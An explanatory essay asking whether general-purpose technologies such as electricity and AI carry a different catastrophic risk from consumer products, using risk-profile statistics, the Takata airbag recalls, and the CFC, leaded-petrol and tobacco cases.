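# Do General-Purpose Technologies Carry a Different Catastrophic Risk from Consumer Technologies?

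## What is being compared

A general-purpose technology is one that much of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. A consumer product, such as a toaster, is a finished article that individuals buy for a limited set of personal or household uses. Both can do harm, but a failure in a general-purpose technology can spread much more widely. A toaster with a faulty thermostat may set fire to a kitchen or even the whole house, but other toasters keep working. If a city's electricity supply fails, its toasters, refrigerators, traffic lights and lifts all stop at once.

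Some writers think general-purpose technologies such as electricity, biotechnology and artificial intelligence differ in kind from consumer technologies because they make civilisation-wide harm possible, which no household appliance does. The question is disputed now because of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, an essay from the Washington think tank ITIF, treats AI as a successor to electricity and computing and predicts that its risks will be manageable, as theirs were. Thompson (2026) reports in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the opposing camp expects AI systems to start building better AI systems, and doubts that any "normal" technology is a precedent for that.

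### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the concept its standard form in 1995, in a paper that asked whether such technologies are "engines of growth". They picked out three features. Many sectors use the technology. It goes on improving long after its introduction. And it makes further invention easier or more profitable in the sectors that use it, so that its effects reach well past its own industry. (Economists shorten the phrase to GPT, which has nothing to do with the GPT in ChatGPT.)

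The electrification of factories illustrates the third feature. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey explain in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that a steam-powered factory drove its machines from one central shaft, and the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which helped make Ford's assembly line possible. Electricity similarly led to new household appliances, such as washing machines, vacuum cleaners and toasters.

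Many important inventions do not behave like this. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. Productivity grew faster while buyers were adopting it. Once the market was saturated, the extra growth stopped, though output per hour stayed at its new, higher level.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has the three features. Their evidence on use depends heavily on who answers the survey. The US Census Bureau's representative sample put the share of firms using any kind of AI at roughly 17 per cent in March 2026, while a McKinsey survey that included many large corporations reported 88 per cent in November 2025. The evidence on improvement is firmer. The cost of training a model of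 a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. The paper's examples of further inventions are coding assistants, agents that handle health-care paperwork, and software kits that let robots use AI models. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a working paper for the OECD, reach a similar conclusion and are similarly guarded.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey define the class differently. Their full list has six criteria: the technology develops along with a cluster of supporting technologies; it enables many others; some of those transform the economy, politics or society; it has no close substitutes; it has a wide array of applications; and it starts out crude and grows more complex. Their preferred short definition requires only that most of the economy use the technology, even if it has few uses. Railways count because nearly every industry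 has people or goods to move, although a railway has no other use. The printing press, the three-masted sailing ship and the motor vehicle also count.

Bekar and colleagues also keep economic effects out of the definition. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put more weight on productivity, and some later economists make a long-lasting effect on the whole economy part of what the term means. Bekar and colleagues object that this makes such effects true by definition, so nobody can ask whether they follow. Their test case is the laser, which is used in observatories, shops and hospitals and made many later developments possible, but fitted into the existing economy without the upheaval that came with most technologies in the class.

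None of these definitions includes harm, and the laser, which is general-purpose on the six-item list, has not threatened civilisation so far. Anyone who claims that general-purpose technologies are more dangerous therefore has to explain how generality leads to large-scale harm.

Bekar and colleagues also treat membership in the class as a matter of degree. The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but the date it became one is debatable. The economic historian Joel Mokyr questions the boundary further. Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, the three economists' earlier book, accepts the internal combustion engine but asks why ships qualify and the screw, the lever and the ball-bearing do not. He thinks the book confuses inputs that go into many goods, such as electric power, with single outputs that have many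 uses, such as transport. For questions of risk, how a technology changes over time probably matters more than the exact boundary. A technology that begins crude and narrow may look fairly harmless when regulators first examine it, and they can learn little from that examination about what it will be able to do forty years later.

### Consumer products, and where the classes overlap

American law defines the other class. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, defines a consumer product as any article, or component part of one, produced or distributed for sale to a consumer, or for a consumer's personal use or enjoyment, in or around a home, in a school, in recreation "or otherwise".

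That definition is very wide, but the statute excludes tobacco, motor vehicles, pesticides, aircraft, boats, drugs, medical devices, cosmetics and food. It also excludes articles subject to a certain federal tax, which are firearms and ammunition according to an editorial note in *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011), a compilation by staff of the CPSC, the commission that enforces the Act. Fairground rides are consumer products unless they are permanently fixed to a site.

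Several of the exclusions cite another statute that already governs the goods, so the list seems to reflect how regulators divide their work more than any judgement about danger. It also excludes some of the products that kill the most consumers. The everyday sense of the term works better for comparing risks. It covers any finished article that an individual buys for personal use, such as a cigarette or a family car, whichever agency regulates it.

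In that everyday sense, the two classes overlap. Households buy cars to get to work and to the shops, but cars run on the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology that also drives tractors, generators and ships. The motor vehicle is itself a general-purpose technology on Bekar and colleagues' wider definition, since nearly every business uses it, but not on their narrower definition, which requires many uses. "The risk of cars" could therefore mean the risk that a particular car's brakes fail, or everything that followed from putting combustion engines into general use, including exhaust gases.

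Chatbots have the same double character. Baily and colleagues describe ChatGPT as a user interface to OpenAI's models, and individuals plainly use it for personal purposes. (Whether software is an "article" under the 1972 Act is a separate legal matter.) They cite a Pew survey in which 64 per cent of American teenagers had used an AI chatbot. But the underlying models also reach people through office software, programming tools and other companies' products. A bad answer to one teenager is comparable to the harm from a toaster, but a flaw in the model itself may appear in every product that relies on it, which makes it more like a fault in the electricity supply.

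The two categories also differ in what "technology" refers to. Bekar and colleagues use the word to mean knowledge of how to do something, and treat the dynamo or the transformer as equipment that embodies part of that knowledge. A consumer product is an object that its maker can recall and its owner can throw away. Nobody can recall the knowledge of how to generate electricity or cut and rejoin DNA, though governments can restrict the equipment and materials that people need to use it.

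### Weapons as a third class

A nuclear bomb is neither a consumer technology nor a general-purpose one, because individuals cannot buy it and most of the economy has no use for it. The physics behind it also led to power stations and medical isotopes, but the bomb itself has a single function. It is nonetheless the clearest case of a technology that could kill on the scale of a civilisation.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, writes that nuclear weapons introduced a "civilization-scale tail risk" in 1945, while ordinary life went on under deterrence and treaties. A tail risk is a small chance of an extreme outcome. He thinks AI combines this risk with the broad economic reach of the Industrial Revolution, so that its typical effects are predictable but its extreme ones might not be. He argues by analogy and does not estimate how likely the extremes are. He also acknowledges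 that the analogy is weak in one respect, because fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas copies of an AI model spread easily once someone has released it.

The nuclear bomb shows that a technology can be catastrophic without being general-purpose. Generality is apparently not enough to cause a catastrophe either, since the laser is general-purpose and has not been catastrophic so far. If generality matters to catastrophic risk, it does so by changing the odds of catastrophe or the routes by which harm spreads.

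### What makes up a risk profile

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. The threshold for that scale is a matter of convention, and legislatures have begun to set their own in law. Comparing two technologies requires the risk profile of each, meaning the whole distribution of harm it may cause, rather than only the chance of catastrophe or a count of past deaths. Four properties of this distribution matter most for the comparison.

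The comparison covers four properties of the harm a technology can do. The first is average harm, meaning the deaths, injuries or losses expected per year, averaged over many years. The second is the worst case, the largest harm the technology could plausibly do in one event. The third is whether harms occur together. House fires in different cities are usually unrelated, while a blackout affects everyone on the grid at once. The fourth is reversibility. A death is final for the person who dies, but a society can rebuild houses, restore power and change its wiring rules. It could not recover in this way from an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss.

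Two hypothetical technologies show why the average is a poor guide on its own. Suppose 10 million units of each are in use, and each unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person in any year. Units of technology A fail independently. Units of technology B all depend on one shared component and fail only when it does, so all 10 million fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

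Both average 1,000 deaths a year (10 million times 1 in 10,000), and an owner of one unit runs the same personal risk with either. But A kills close to 1,000 people every year, and a year with 1,200 deaths would occur less than once in a hundred million years. B kills nobody in 9,999 years out of 10,000 and 10 million people in the remaining year.

Suppose that a safety agency has a century of records. Technology A will have killed about 100,000 people, and the agency will know its death rate very precisely. Technology B has a 99 per cent chance of having killed no one. In that case B would look safe from its records alone, and the agency would have to look inside it and find the shared component to learn otherwise. A long, clean safety record is therefore strong evidence about risks like A's but weak evidence about risks like B's. But a harmless technology would also have a clean record,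 so the absence of disasters is not a sign of hidden danger.

### Risk over time

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Even a small annual rate adds up over many years. If a catastrophe is defined as the death of 10 million people, the hazard rate is 1 in 10,000 a year for technology B and effectively zero for technology A, although A kills people all the time.

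Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk for that period. The probability S of getting through the period without a catastrophe is then

S = exp(−cumulative risk)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Take a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year for 100 years. The cumulative risk is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and exp(−0.1) is about 0.905, so the chance of survival is roughly 90 per cent. The long way round gives the same answer. Surviving the century means surviving each year in turn, with a chance of 0.999 each time, and 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times is also about 0.905. The cumulative risk is not itself a probability, and over a long enough period it can exceed 1.

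The long-run chance of survival depends heavily on whether the hazard rate stays constant or falls. If it stays at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of survival is 37 per cent after 1,000 years and keeps falling towards zero. If it starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every fifty years, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 93 per cent. Hazard rates from separate sources add together, so a new technology with its own hazard raises the total unless it lowers another hazard by at least as much. A faster way of making vaccines might do this by lowering the hazard from natural pandemics.

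## Why harm from consumer products is usually large in total but limited in any one event

Consumer products are involved in tens of thousands of American deaths a year, nearly always one or a few at a time. *Consumer Product-Related Injuries and Deaths in the United States* (Schroeder, 2026), a CPSC staff report, estimates an average of 59,100 deaths a year from 2021 to 2023, or 17.8 per 100,000 people. Of the estimated 59,900 deaths in 2023, 41,960 (more than 70 per cent) involved falls, mostly by elderly people. Fires accounted for 3,150, suffocation for 2,220 and electric current for 140.

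Injuries are far more common. About 38.8 million people sought medical attention for a product-related injury in 2024, and emergency departments treated about 15.1 million of them. Stairs, ramps, landings and floors were involved in about a fifth of all the injuries.

"Product-related" means only that a product was involved. If an elderly man slips on a sound staircase and dies, his death counts, because stairs are on the CPSC's list. CPSC staff estimate the total from national records of accidental deaths rather than by investigating each death. They pick out the causes likely to involve products under the agency's authority, then estimate the relevant share of each from where the deaths happened. The total cannot show whether a product was defective, its owner was careless, or neither.

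Counts based on individual death certificates are much smaller. The CPSC's *2024 Report to the President and Congress* links 30 deaths to general household appliances, based on certificates the agency bought for the year to September 2022. This is a minimum because the agency cannot afford every relevant certificate and some do not name the product.

The total cost of these harms is uncertain. The CPSC (2026) puts the cost of deaths, injuries and property damage at more than $1 trillion a year, but its press release gives no breakdown. The cost table in its 2024 report covers only injuries treated in emergency departments, yet the entries, taken at face value, add up to about $3.2 trillion. The trillion-dollar figure is probably best read as a sign that the cost is very large.

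### Why the total hardly moves

Suppose that every American runs a small risk of a product-related death each year, and that one person's death has no bearing on anyone else's. The number of deaths then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a yearly total strays from the average, is the square root of the variance:

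√59,100 ≈ 243

The standard deviation is 0.4 per cent of the annual total. In about 95 years out of 100, the number of deaths would be within 500 of the average. A doubling would be 243 standard deviations away, so chance alone could not produce it.

Real deaths are not fully independent. Schroeder's figures imply about 57,800 deaths in 2021 and 59,600 in 2022, a bigger rise than chance alone would normally produce. One cause is that the population is ageing, and old people die from falls far more often than young people. Ageing cannot be the only cause, because the age-adjusted death rate has also risen in most years since 2000. But such causes act slowly, and the rise from 2021 to 2022 was only about 3 per cent.

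Accidents that kill several people at once also make little difference. If every product-related death came in a group of four, as when a fire kills a whole family, the standard deviation would double to about 486, still less than 1 per cent of the total. Doubling the total in a single year would take tens of thousands of extra deaths, far more than any house fire could cause.

Consumer products are therefore much like technology A in the earlier example, and their past death tolls are a good guide to next year's.

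### How a dangerous product gets corrected

Correcting a dangerous product usually starts with reports of harm. A sample of hospital emergency departments sends the CPSC almost 400,000 product-related cases a year, some within 24 hours of the incident. Companies must report serious injuries to the agency, and doctors, fire officials and consumers can file reports on a public website. A single report may describe a freak accident, but several about the same model suggest a fault.

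Investigators then interview victims and witnesses, test products, and work out how the person, the product and the surroundings combined to cause the injury. If the product is to blame, the maker usually recalls it and offers a repair, a replacement or a refund. Murray (2025) notes in *Safe At Home in 2025?*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, that companies carry out nearly all CPSC recalls voluntarily. When a company refuses, the agency can warn the public or begin a court case that may last years.

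A recall covers units already sold, while a new safety standard changes those made later. Adult bed rails, which help frail people get up, can trap a user's head, neck or chest. Bed Handles Inc. recalled one type in 2014 after three deaths, and other companies later recalled theirs. In 2023 the CPSC replaced the weaker voluntary standard with a mandatory one for every rail made after 21 August of that year.

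Lawsuits give companies a financial reason to take part in this. Injured people and their families can sue for compensation, and the CPSC can go to court to force a recall.

Murray counts 305 recall announcements in 2024, for products linked to 869 injuries and 15 deaths. Axios' *Injuries from recalled products reach 8-year high* adds that the recalls covered more than 83 million units. That is roughly one reported injury for every 95,000 units, though some injuries presumably went unreported. Not all of the deaths happened in 2024, since five were of infants who died in one model of swing between 2012 and 2022. Another ten deaths involved products whose makers would not agree to a recall.

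These numbers are tiny compared with 59,100. Most product-related deaths are falls, and recalls can do little to prevent falls on ordinary stairs. The steady national total is therefore weak evidence of how well recalls work. The number of recalls is also a poor measure of danger. The CPSC issued a record 542 recalls and warnings in 2025, up 32 per cent on the year before, but stricter enforcement could raise the count as easily as more dangerous products could.

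### Takata's airbags

The largest vehicle recall in American history shows the whole process and how slow it can be. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that ended up in the cars of 19 manufacturers. An inflator contains a propellant that burns in a crash and fills the bag with gas. In the defective inflators, years of humidity and changing temperatures broke down the propellant. It then burned too fast and could burst the metal casing, throwing fragments at the people in the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handled the case because the CPSC has no authority over cars.

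The first known inflator rupture happened in a Honda Accord in Alabama in May 2004. Honda and Takata told NHTSA they believed it was an anomaly. Another inflator burst in Arizona in February 2007, and three more had burst by the end of 2008. Takata had made all of them around the autumn of 2000, so a bad batch seemed a reasonable explanation.

Honda's first recall, in November 2008, covered only 4,000 cars, according to The Fiscal Times' *Timeline* (2014). In May 2009 metal fragments from an airbag killed a teenager in Oklahoma. Honda recalled another 510,000 cars that July, and a second driver died in December.

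The bad-batch explanation turned out to be too narrow. NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2016) records that in April 2013 Takata also reported a defect in passenger-side airbags, which hot and humid conditions made worse. JURIST's *Takata company pleads guilty to air bag fraud* (2017) reports that the company admitted supplying false test data from 2000 to 2015, and that executives hid this from carmakers even after airbags had begun to injure people. JURIST's *Japan Takata company pleads guilty, agrees to pay $1 billion fine* (2017) reports that the court ordered Takata to pay $1 billion: $850 million to carmakers, $125 million to victims and a $25 million fine. Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017.

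Repairs started slowly. In November 2014, Honda and Toyota each said that owners had brought in fewer than 6 per cent of their recalled cars for repair, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014), and replacement parts were scarce. From 2016, NHTSA scheduled the oldest cars in the hottest, most humid places first. Some owners received a new inflator of the same defective type as a stopgap, because a new one was less likely to explode than an old one. NHTSA also told owners not to disable their airbags, because even a recalled airbag was much more likely to protect them than hurt them.

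Buretta (2020), the independent monitor of the recalls, reports in *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* that carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million inflators by December 2020. The completion rate was 79 per cent across the first ten of twelve repair groups, whereas recalls of similarly old cars tend to stall at around 60 per cent. Carmakers did better when they used frequent phone calls, texts and home visits, and sent mechanics to owners.

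The Takata repairs are still not complete. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled more than 1.1 million additional U.S. vehicles with a later type of Takata inflator that contains a drying agent. Inquisitr's *Honda and Toyota recall more than 1.1 million U.S. vehicles* (2026) reports that Honda's monitoring had found signs of propellant breakdown in some of these inflators, but that the company knew of no ruptures in the cars it was recalling, so this recall came before any known injury. But many of the original airbags remain on the road. On 1 December 2026 the trustee of a victims' compensation fund asked states to require owners to complete the repair before renewing a registration or transferring a car, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026).

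NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States, and people have alleged at least 400 injuries, from about 67 million recalled airbags. All of the airbags came from one supplier, Takata, but an inflator normally burst only when its own car crashed, and only if its propellant had decayed far enough. The deaths therefore occurred separately over many years, and the early ones were a warning, though Honda and Takata were slow to act on it.

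### What correction depends on

The process works only if people can see the harm, investigators can trace its cause, the harm appears soon after the sale, the maker can pay, and someone can withdraw the units. Ordinary products often don't meet all of these conditions.

Takata's defect left obvious physical evidence, and investigators could match a burst inflator to a factory and a production date. Illness from long contact with a chemical rarely leaves such clear evidence. The CPSC has no cost estimates for many of these illnesses, though it expects them to be numerous and expensive. Tobacco, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons also did slow harm that was hard to trace.

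The longer a fault takes to appear, the more units the company sells in the meantime. If a company sells a million heaters a year, it has a million to recall if a fault shows up after one year, but ten million if it takes ten years, and many of those will belong to second or third owners. Takata's airbag propellant took years to decay, so its inflators had spread through much of the American car fleet before the extent of the problem became clear.

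Takata could not have paid for everything. Repairs continued after its bankruptcy because the carmakers were solvent and had to provide them free. Buyers of cheap goods online may have no such company to turn to. In 2024 the CPSC issued 63 warnings about products whose makers had refused a recall, and all but four were sold only online. In three other cases, according to Murray, companies agreed to a recall and then backed out, leaving customers without a refund, repair or replacement.

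Withdrawing the units is hard even for cars, which have registered owners. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 65.8 per cent for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The rate is about 87 per cent for cars up to three years old, but it falls as cars age. In older recalls, up to 30 per cent of unrepaired cars change owner, or have owners who change address, every year. One manufacturer found that about 45 per cent of owners with an outstanding recall might not be receiving its notices. Dealers may not sell new cars with an open recall, but the ban does not cover used cars.

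Most household goods have no register of owners. Electrolux recalled about 200,000 electric ranges in 2009 because their heating elements could switch on by themselves. Murray reports that the company received 212 more complaints over the next fifteen years, including reports of 14 fires and eight burn injuries. Electrolux had offered owners a repair or, failing that, $50 towards a new range, though the recalled ranges had cost at least $1,000. Some owners may have thought the offer was not worth the trouble, and others may never have heard of the recall.

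A recall can also fail because the repair does not work. Black + Decker recalled about half a million garment steamers in 2022 because they could spray hot water on users. It later received 317 more complaints, including 94 about steamers it had already repaired or redesigned. In 2024 it widened the recall and offered full refunds.

Many recalls come too late to prevent repeated deaths. Fisher-Price recalled more than 2 million infant swings in October 2024, twelve years after the first of five deaths involving them. Essential Medical Supply recalled its bed rails in December 2021, nine years after a man died using one. Two more users died after the recall. Such delays may come from a late report, a slow investigation or a reluctant company, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

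When correction fails in these ways, the harm lasts longer and the total grows. But the worst single accident stays about the same size, because a faulty range left unrepaired for fifteen years can still burn down only the building it is in and perhaps the one next door.

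## When consumer products have done harm on a global scale

That limit applies to products that burn, trap or cut the people near them, but not to products that release something into the air. The gas in a spray can may never hurt the person who buys it and still damage the atmosphere everyone shares. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did this for decades, and they are the best counterexample to the claim that consumer goods cannot be catastrophic.

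### How spray cans and refrigerators thinned the ozone layer

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, which chemists introduced as refrigerants after 1928. They liquefy easily and react with almost nothing. Centro Mario Molina's *Research on chlorofluorocarbons designated a chemical landmark* explains that they replaced toxic or flammable refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. CFCs therefore made homes safer by the ordinary standards of product safety.

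Much of the CFCs ended up in the air. A spray can released some with every press of the button. Refrigerators leaked them when they broke, and according to Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ5. A Mystery Solved*, repairmen often began by opening a valve and letting the CFCs evaporate. In 1974 spray cans accounted for about half of the world's CFC use. The rest went into refrigeration, air conditioning, foams and solvents.

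Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift for decades, some for as long as a century, until they reach the stratosphere. The ozone there absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet (UV) radiation. At that height the UV is also strong enough to split a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule, and the chlorine (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

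In the first reaction, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, the chlorine loses that atom to a free oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a more stable compound, so a fairly small quantity of gas could thin the ozone layer around the whole planet.

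Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in *Nature* in June 1974. Rowland had heard that CFCs were building up in the air and suggested that Molina find out what became of them. The United States decided in 1976 to ban CFCs in most spray cans after 1978, and Canada and some Scandinavian countries also introduced bans. Western Oregon University's *International Agreements on CFC Usage* points out that these bans were based on prediction, since nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

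In 1985, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that average ozone over their Antarctic station in October 1984 was nearly half what it had been in the early 1970s. The 1974 theory was right about the cause but had not predicted that the loss would be so fast or would occur over Antarctica. Icy clouds form in the stratosphere during the Antarctic winter, and reactions on their surfaces convert harmless chlorine compounds into forms that can destroy ozone. When sunlight returns in spring, much of the ozone disappears within weeks.

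Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The original text required industrial countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s, but later amendments required a full phase-out. Every country has ratified the treaty, and according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), none has used its right to withdraw. The World Meteorological Organization estimates that countries have phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026).

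### What might have happened without the treaty

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a world in which no government ever regulated these chemicals and production grew by 3 per cent a year. In the model, the world has lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Severe polar losses last all year instead of one season. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years because the air there has become cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, skin-burning radiation in the northern mid-latitudes has more than doubled in summer.

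Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, also assumed growth of 3 per cent a year, and added the effect of UV on plants. In their scenario, the ozone layer collapses worldwide in the 2040s. Stronger UV stunts plants, so they absorb less carbon dioxide and more of it stays in the air. By the end of the century, plants and soils hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon than they would with the treaty, and the extra carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.5 to 1.0 °C.

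Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* attributes 0.8 °C of the projected 2.5 °C of extra warming by 2100 to the lost plant carbon and the other 1.7 °C to the CFCs themselves, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The 1.7 °C figure comes from earlier research. About two thirds of the warming would therefore occur even if plants tolerated UV far better than the model assumes.

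The two studies are not independent, because Paul Newman and Luke Oman worked on both and the growth rate is the same. At 3 per cent a year, use doubles about every 23 years and grows about 26-fold between 1990 and 2100. For this to happen, the market for refrigerators, foams and sprays could never become saturated. According to Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the 2021 scenario also requires people never to realise that CFCs harm ozone, even when the effects become obvious in the 2040s. Young himself said he hoped the world would never have got that far.

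Actual production stayed at about 1 million tons a year from 1974 to 1990, according to a 1995 article from AIP, the American Institute of Physics. But this was after the warning, so it doesn't show how production would have grown without one. Spray-can use fell while other uses kept growing, and the two roughly cancelled out. An account reproduced by History of Information puts the growth rate in 1976 at 10 per cent a year. For a world that had received no warning, the assumed 3 per cent is probably modest for the first few decades and much too high for a whole century.

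Errors in the plant model could also make its results too high or too low. It applies one kind of UV damage to all vegetation, although species differ. In the model, UV exposure can shrink plants but never kill them, which is why Young told Coastal Review (2021) that the results were conservative.

The models are good evidence that CFCs could have wrecked the ozone layer. They project changes in radiation, plants and temperature, but not deaths or the probability that people would have let the damage happen. It is uncertain whether the result would have threatened civilisation. In the 2009 simulation, about a third of the ozone remains in 2065, so the planet would still have had some protection, but farmers everywhere would have faced stronger UV and a hotter climate at the same time.

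### Leaded petrol and cigarettes

Thomas Midgley, the engineer who led the development of CFCs, had already found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Refiners added it to petrol from the 1920s, and exhaust fumes spread the lead through air, dust and soil. Lead impairs children's brain development and raises adults' risk of heart disease. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

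Estimates of deaths from lead vary widely. The World Health Organization (WHO) attributes more than 1.5 million deaths in 2021 to lead exposure. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, writing in *The Lancet Planetary Health* in 2023, estimated that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019 (range 2.3 million to 8.3 million). Their figure is higher mainly because they counted more of the ways lead damages the heart, beyond its effect on blood pressure. Both figures include lead from paint, batteries, cookware and other sources as well as petrol, and nobody can cleanly separate petrol's share.

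Cigarettes have killed more people than any other consumer product. The WHO estimates that tobacco now kills more than 7 million people a year, including about 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke. Its earlier estimate was more than 8 million, which gives some idea of the uncertainty. Researchers calculate these totals by comparing death rates among smokers and non-smokers, because doctors usually cannot prove that smoking caused a particular heart attack. The usual estimate for the United States is about 480,000 deaths a year, eight times the CPSC's total for all products under its authority.

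### Slow tolls and sudden catastrophes

Tobacco kills 10 million people in less than a year and a half, the same number that Technology B, the hypothetical product whose units all fail together, kills in a single failure. Whether both count as catastrophes depends on the definition.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, counts a catastrophe that kills 10 million people as global. Tobacco killed roughly 100 million in the twentieth century, so it qualifies if deaths over many years may be added together. A 2016 report by the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, set a much higher threshold of about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. Its definition covers "events or processes", so a slow toll could qualify, but tobacco has not come near that number. Definitions that require a single event or incident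 exclude tobacco regardless of the number of deaths.

Gradual and sudden harm are worth distinguishing because the same number of deaths may have worse consequences when they happen at once. The seven million deaths a year from smoking are spread over every country. They do not stop farms, hospitals or governments from working, and the world's population has kept growing. The same number of deaths in one week and one region might cause a collapse that killed many more people. This difference does not make the smokers' deaths matter less. The risk profile of cigarettes combines enormous average harm with a very small worst single event.

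Unregulated CFCs would have been different from both. The damage would have built up slowly, as tobacco's does, but it would have reached everyone through the same atmosphere. In the 2009 model, the tropical ozone collapse itself takes only five years. A definition limited to sudden causes would exclude a slow process like this, even if it ended in a global catastrophe.

### Why ordinary correction did not work

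CFCs and leaded petrol broke nearly all of the conditions that recalls and lawsuits depend on, and cigarettes broke several.

Much of the harm fell on people outside the buyer's household. A woman in Australia who developed skin cancer had no way to connect it with a can of deodorant in Ohio, and ozone loss could be detected only with instruments. Lead from gasoline reached children whose parents did not own a car. Cigarettes are a partial exception, since most of the people they kill are smokers.

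The damage also persisted. Withdrawing a product prevents new harm, but it doesn't remove refrigerant gas that has already escaped or lead that is already in roadside soil. With cigarettes, the harm persists mainly because addiction keeps people buying a product they know is dangerous.

All three dangers stayed hidden because the harm was delayed. CFCs took decades to reach the stratosphere and do their damage, and smokers usually fall ill decades after they start. By the time the harm appeared, companies had sold enormous quantities, and much of the harm was already on its way.

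It was hard to compensate people for harm from products sold this widely. Hundreds of millions of people bought products containing CFCs from many brands, and everyone on Earth was a potential victim. A court could not have traced one person's illness to one manufacturer's gas, and the loss of the ozone layer was more than any company could have paid for. American tobacco companies did agree in 1998 to pay the states more than $200 billion over 25 years, but they could raise cigarette prices to cover the payments, and they continued to sell cigarettes.

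The largest single use of CFCs in 1974 was the spray can, and people released the gas by using the can exactly as its maker intended, so the harm came partly from ordinary consumer use. A defender of the original claim could still object, with some justification, that CFCs were an industrial chemical that happened to be in consumer goods, because the danger came from the combined emissions of many products.

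### Did slowness make these harms manageable?

All three harms built up over decades, which gave people time to find the cause and act. The recovery of the ozone layer is the best evidence for this. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. It cites a 2022 scientific assessment that projected ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

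The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes Newman's estimate that the hole, which peaked at 10.5 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. The damage is reversible, but the same article puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s, about a century after Molina and Rowland's warning.

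That success depended partly on the structure of the industry. A small number of chemical companies, of which DuPont was the largest, made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could limit production at the factories without having to find every refrigerator. DuPont came to support international limits in 1986. Limits were less costly for the company under a treaty that also bound its competitors.

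Substitutes helped as well. Some spray-can makers were already switching to other propellants before 1974, and the early American ban covered a use for which replacements existed. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. Hydrofluorocarbons, the gases that eventually took their place, do not deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, so countries agreed in 2016 to phase them down too. Still, Richard Stolarski, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, said the treaty had worked better than he expected.

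The timing of the science was partly luck. Researchers were already studying ozone chemistry in the early 1970s because of plans for fleets of supersonic airliners, and British scientists had been measuring Antarctic ozone since the 1950s for reasons unrelated to CFCs. Without the 1974 paper, those measurements would probably still have revealed the hole in the 1980s. But scientists would only then have started looking for the cause, and if CFC production had grown by 3 per cent a year from 1974, it would have been about 60 per cent higher by 1990. The likely result is a deeper hole and a later treaty, rather than the ozone collapse shown in the models.

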